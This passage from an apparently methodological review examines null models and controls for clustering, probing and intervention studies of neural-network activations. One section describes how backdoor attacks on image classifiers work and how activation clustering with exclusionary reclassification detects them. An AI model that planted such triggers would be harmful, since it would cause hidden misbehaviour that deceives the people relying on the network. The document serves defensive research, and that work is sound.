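where z is a vector of independent standard normal values and L is a matrix for which LLᵀ = Σ. The artificial cloud has the same centre as the real one and is elongated in the same directions, but it has a single peak.

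The whole pipeline has to be rerun on each artificial data set, including any rescaling, dimension reduction and choice of k. If the researcher picked k = 5 because it gave the best silhouette score, k has to be chosen by the same rule each time. If the result is often 5 on the artificial data too, getting 5 on the real data doesn't support the claim that there are five clusters.

SigClust already uses a single Gaussian as its null model for clustering. The same comparison could be extended to the probe, mainly to show how little its accuracy differs between real and artificial data. For example, suppose the activations vary along one line and form two equal Gaussian groups whose means are 4 within-group standard deviations apart. Artificial data drawn from a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance has no dip in density in the middle. If the probe misplaces the border by 0.1 within-group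 standard deviations, it scores 99.5% on the real groups and 98.2% on the artificial data. Both accuracies are high, but the silhouette scores differ more, at about 0.70 and 0.55. Researchers should therefore report the separation of the clusters as well as the probe's accuracy, each with its range over the artificial data sets.

The covariance of high-dimensional activations is hard to estimate. With 4,096 dimensions, it has more than eight million separate entries, and if the sample has fewer activations than dimensions, the estimated variance is zero in some directions. One remedy is to reduce the real activations to a few dozen dimensions and generate the Gaussian data in that reduced space. As with SigClust, a clear difference from the Gaussian data doesn't by itself prove that there are groups.

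### Untrained networks

Even if the activations form groups, the groups may come from the input rather than from what the network learned, because the same word produces similar activations wherever it occurs. Researchers can check this by running the analysis on a network with random weights.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this control to sparse autoencoders, which find features in activations without labels. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on the activations of five versions of each model:

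- the normal trained model;
- a model with all its weights replaced by Gaussian noise, with the mean and variance of each original weight matrix;
- the same, except that the input and output word vectors kept their trained values;
- the model as it was before training began;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each input token's vector.

They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A larger language model wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the marked tokens in other texts activated the feature. The score was the AUROC of these judgements.

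In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the version with noisy inputs scored close to chance. The test can therefore detect when regular structure is missing, but it can't show whether the structure comes from training or from the text. In the smallest models, the trained version had a clearer advantage.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and this did distinguish the trained models from the randomised ones. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, which would fit more abstract features. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not increase in the same way, so many features responded to only one or a few tokens. The researchers claim that good average scores don't show that autoencoders learn anything extra from trained models, but they do not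 claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra.

The same control would help interpret the study of BERT in which annotators found 87% of clusters meaningful. If they also found most clusters from an untrained BERT meaningful, similar words in the input could explain much of the original result.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a significance test. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis without correction for multiple comparisons found regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. To avoid similar errors, the paper proposes also applying the interpretability method to many randomised networks and calculating the p-value as in the random-cell comparison above. Twenty randomised networks are enough for a p-value just below 0.05.

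The paper tests probes on three tasks, each with 100 randomised networks. In the first, probes used BERT's average activations to predict the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised models. In the second, probes predicted parts of speech in 500 sentences, and only those on BERT's middle layers beat the randomised models. The other layers can still contain grammatical information, because much of it is already available from the input word vectors and survives random processing.

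The third test used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The randomised models kept the trained word vectors and had random weights only in the later layers. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the randomised ones. This supports the claim that the trained layers add spatial information, but most of the probe's success came from the word vectors.

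For a cluster-then-predict pipeline, the useful scores in this test are cluster separation, agreement with outside labels, and human ratings. Probe accuracy is the wrong score because a linear probe could recover k-means labels almost perfectly in both networks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating the activations as a null model that takes little compute. This control cannot help when the pipeline uses k-means and an ordinary linear probe. A rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so k-means finds the same clusters, and applying the same rotation to the probe's weights gives the same predictions.

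### Clusters from a second view

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud et al., 2024) avoids the circular design by taking the labels from one kind of measurement and the predictors from another. It studies about 16,000 sparse-autoencoder features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each feature has a direction in activation space, which the autoencoder uses to reconstruct activations, and a record of the texts in which it is active.

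To obtain the labels, they ran 50,000 documents through the model, split the text into blocks of 256 tokens and counted how often each pair of features was active in the same block. They then used spectral clustering, which groups items by pairwise similarity, to divide the features into "lobes". With two lobes, one contained features for code and mathematics and the other contained features for English prose. With three, the English features split mainly into those for short messages and dialogue and those for long scientific texts.

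This clustering did not directly use the feature directions. Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 80% of the features to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, then measured balanced accuracy on the other 20%. For the null model, they retrained the classifier with random unit vectors in place of the directions. Balanced accuracy with the real directions was 74 standard deviations above the null results. They also clustered the features by direction and measured how well these clusters agreed with the lobes. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the agreement after shuffling the cluster labels.

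Li and colleagues show that features with similar directions tend to be active in the same documents, and conclude that the lobes are "real and not a statistical fluke". But they tested the null hypothesis that lobes and directions are unrelated, which could also be rejected if features ranged smoothly from code to prose without forming separate lobes.

The number of standard deviations above chance measures certainty that a relation exists, rather than its strength. With two equal lobes and 3,200 held-out features, an accuracy of only 60% would be about 11 standard deviations above chance.

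The two views may not be fully independent either. An autoencoder's features often respond to roughly the same directions they use to reconstruct activations, so features with similar directions may be active together partly because of how autoencoders work. Repeating the analysis on an untrained Gemma would help separate this effect from anything the model learned.

### Permuting outside labels

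Human labels provide another independent view. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, used 36,308 Reddit comments, each with one of 28 labels (27 emotions plus neutral). They gave the comments to seven language models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters and asked which emotion each comment expressed. Then they clustered the activations at the end of the prompt without using the labels.

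Among all values of k from 2 to 35, the silhouette score was highest at k = 2 in all seven models. The two clusters were related to whether an emotion was positive or negative. Matching each cluster to the sentiment it fitted best gave a balanced accuracy of 78–84% on the positive and negative comments.

This match is evidence that the models' activations reflect sentiment, but not that they form two groups. The silhouette cannot select k = 1, and the study has no Gaussian null model. If both sentiment and the activations varied along a continuum, a correlation of 0.81 between them would also give a match of 80%. Iyer and colleagues describe a broad division related to sentiment rather than exactly two categories of emotion.

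They used a permutation test to check a narrower claim, that related emotions tend to share clusters. The data set sorts the 28 labels into seven families (nervousness belongs with fear, for example). With k = 28, two comments with different labels from the same family shared a cluster 5–6% of the time, compared with about 3% for comments from different families. The researchers randomly reassigned the emotions to families 10,000 times, keeping the family sizes the same, and recalculated the difference each time. In every model the p-value was 0.0001, the smallest this test can give.

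This test has a null hypothesis that could be true, unlike a permutation test on cluster labels, because people defined the families without looking at the activations. Shuffling whole emotions between families tests only whether the families matter. Shuffling the labels of individual comments would also break up the emotions, and the test could then reject the null hypothesis merely because comments with the same emotion resemble one another.

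The result depends partly on the clustering method. It held for k-means across different starting points, nearby layers and several values of k. But with hierarchical clustering and a different distance measure, the difference between families was significant in only 10–80% of the settings, depending on the model.

Linear probes predicted the 28 labels to some extent (average F1 across labels of 0.36–0.40), even though the labels did not form clean clusters. Iyer and colleagues conclude that neither clustering nor probing shows that a model uses these distinctions when it generates text.

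### Testing whether a split matters

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) presents a pipeline in which k-means always returns two clusters. The pipeline is meant to find training examples that an attacker has added to create a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger. In one experiment, the attacker adds a picture of a sticky note to images of stop signs and labels them as speed limits. The trained network then recognises ordinary stop signs but classifies any stop sign with a sticky note as a speed limit.

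The method collects the last hidden layer's activations for all training images in a class, reduces their dimensionality, and runs k-means with k = 2. In a class with a backdoor, the two clusters usually separate the attacker's images from the legitimate ones. But k-means also splits every clean class in two, so finding two clusters doesn't indicate an attack.

Chen and colleagues therefore add a separate test, which they call exclusionary reclassification. They remove a suspicious cluster, train a new network on the remaining data and use it to classify the removed images. They then calculate

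l/p

where l is the number of images that the new network assigns to their original label, and p is the number it assigns to the most common other class. By default, a score below 1 counts as evidence of an attack.

For example, if 75 images labelled as speed limits form a cluster, and the new network classifies 70 as stop signs and 5 as speed limits, the score is 5/70, or 0.07. The cluster is probably the result of an attack. If k-means has only separated bright images from dark ones, the new network might classify 72 as speed limits and 2 as stop signs, for a score of 36. The clusters could be equally easy to predict in both cases, but the new network's classifications distinguish them because it was not trained on the suspicious labels.

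The test is for a specific question about mislabelled images. A high score doesn't mean the split is meaningless, because bright and dark images could still form separate groups. Researchers therefore need to decide what difference a meaningful cluster should make before they adapt the idea to concepts.

Retraining a network takes a lot of computation, so Chen and colleagues also suggest simpler checks. One is the silhouette score, with a recommended threshold of 0.10–0.15 if no trusted data are available. Later results show that relying on separation alone is risky. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compares silhouette scores for clean images with those for mixtures of clean and backdoored images, using backdoors that arose in normal training without an attacker. The two sets of scores overlapped, and many clean sets scored among the highest. *An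 Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds that a subtle trigger, such as a single changed pixel, may not produce well-separated activations.

### Interventions with arbitrary groups

Interventions test the use claim, and their usual control is a random direction of the same length. This control can be too weak. If ten principal components hold half of the variance in 768-dimensional activations, a uniformly random direction has on average only 1.3% of its squared length in those components. It mostly changes the activations in ways that rarely occur, which may have little effect on the output. Drawing the random directions from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations makes the comparison fairer, because about half of their squared length then lies in those ten components.

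Even a fair random direction doesn't test whether the particular cluster matters, which is why the LACOAT experiment also needed a comparison with arbitrary groups from the same class. A proposed procedure compares three interventions on the same inputs:

1. Subtract the centroid of the input's cluster.
2. Subtract random directions with the same length and the activations' covariance.
3. Subtract the centroids of arbitrary groups, which have the same size and predicted class as the cluster and come from random cells or random samples of activations.

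The third intervention should also use vectors of the same length. The groups have to be the same size because a mean of only a few activations keeps more of their individual variation.

If the cluster centroid changes 44% of predictions, random directions change 1%, and arbitrary groups change 43%, the division into clusters adds almost nothing. If arbitrary groups change only 10%, there is much better evidence that the cluster matters. If clusters change more predictions than random samples do, that shows only that location within the class matters, because even a random cell's members resemble one another. If clusters also change more predictions than random cells do, that supports the clusters' particular borders.

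A control needs more than one random direction or arbitrary group, because some have a large effect by chance, as in the steering experiment by Sahoo and colleagues.

A researcher who intervenes only in the layer with the clearest clusters may miss an effect elsewhere. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) translated activations from many parts of language models into predictions of the next word. The parts where a behaviour was easiest to see were not always those where interventions worked best.

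An intervention with no effect is also weak evidence that a network doesn't use a piece of information, because the network can carry the same information along several paths. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Setting just one node to 0 never changes the output, because the other still carries the input, so testing each node this way would suggest that the network uses neither. Setting both to 0 changes the output whenever the input is 1. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 also changes the output, which shows that A matters. The corresponding test for clusters is to add a cluster's centroid to activations from outside the cluster, as well as subtracting it from those inside.
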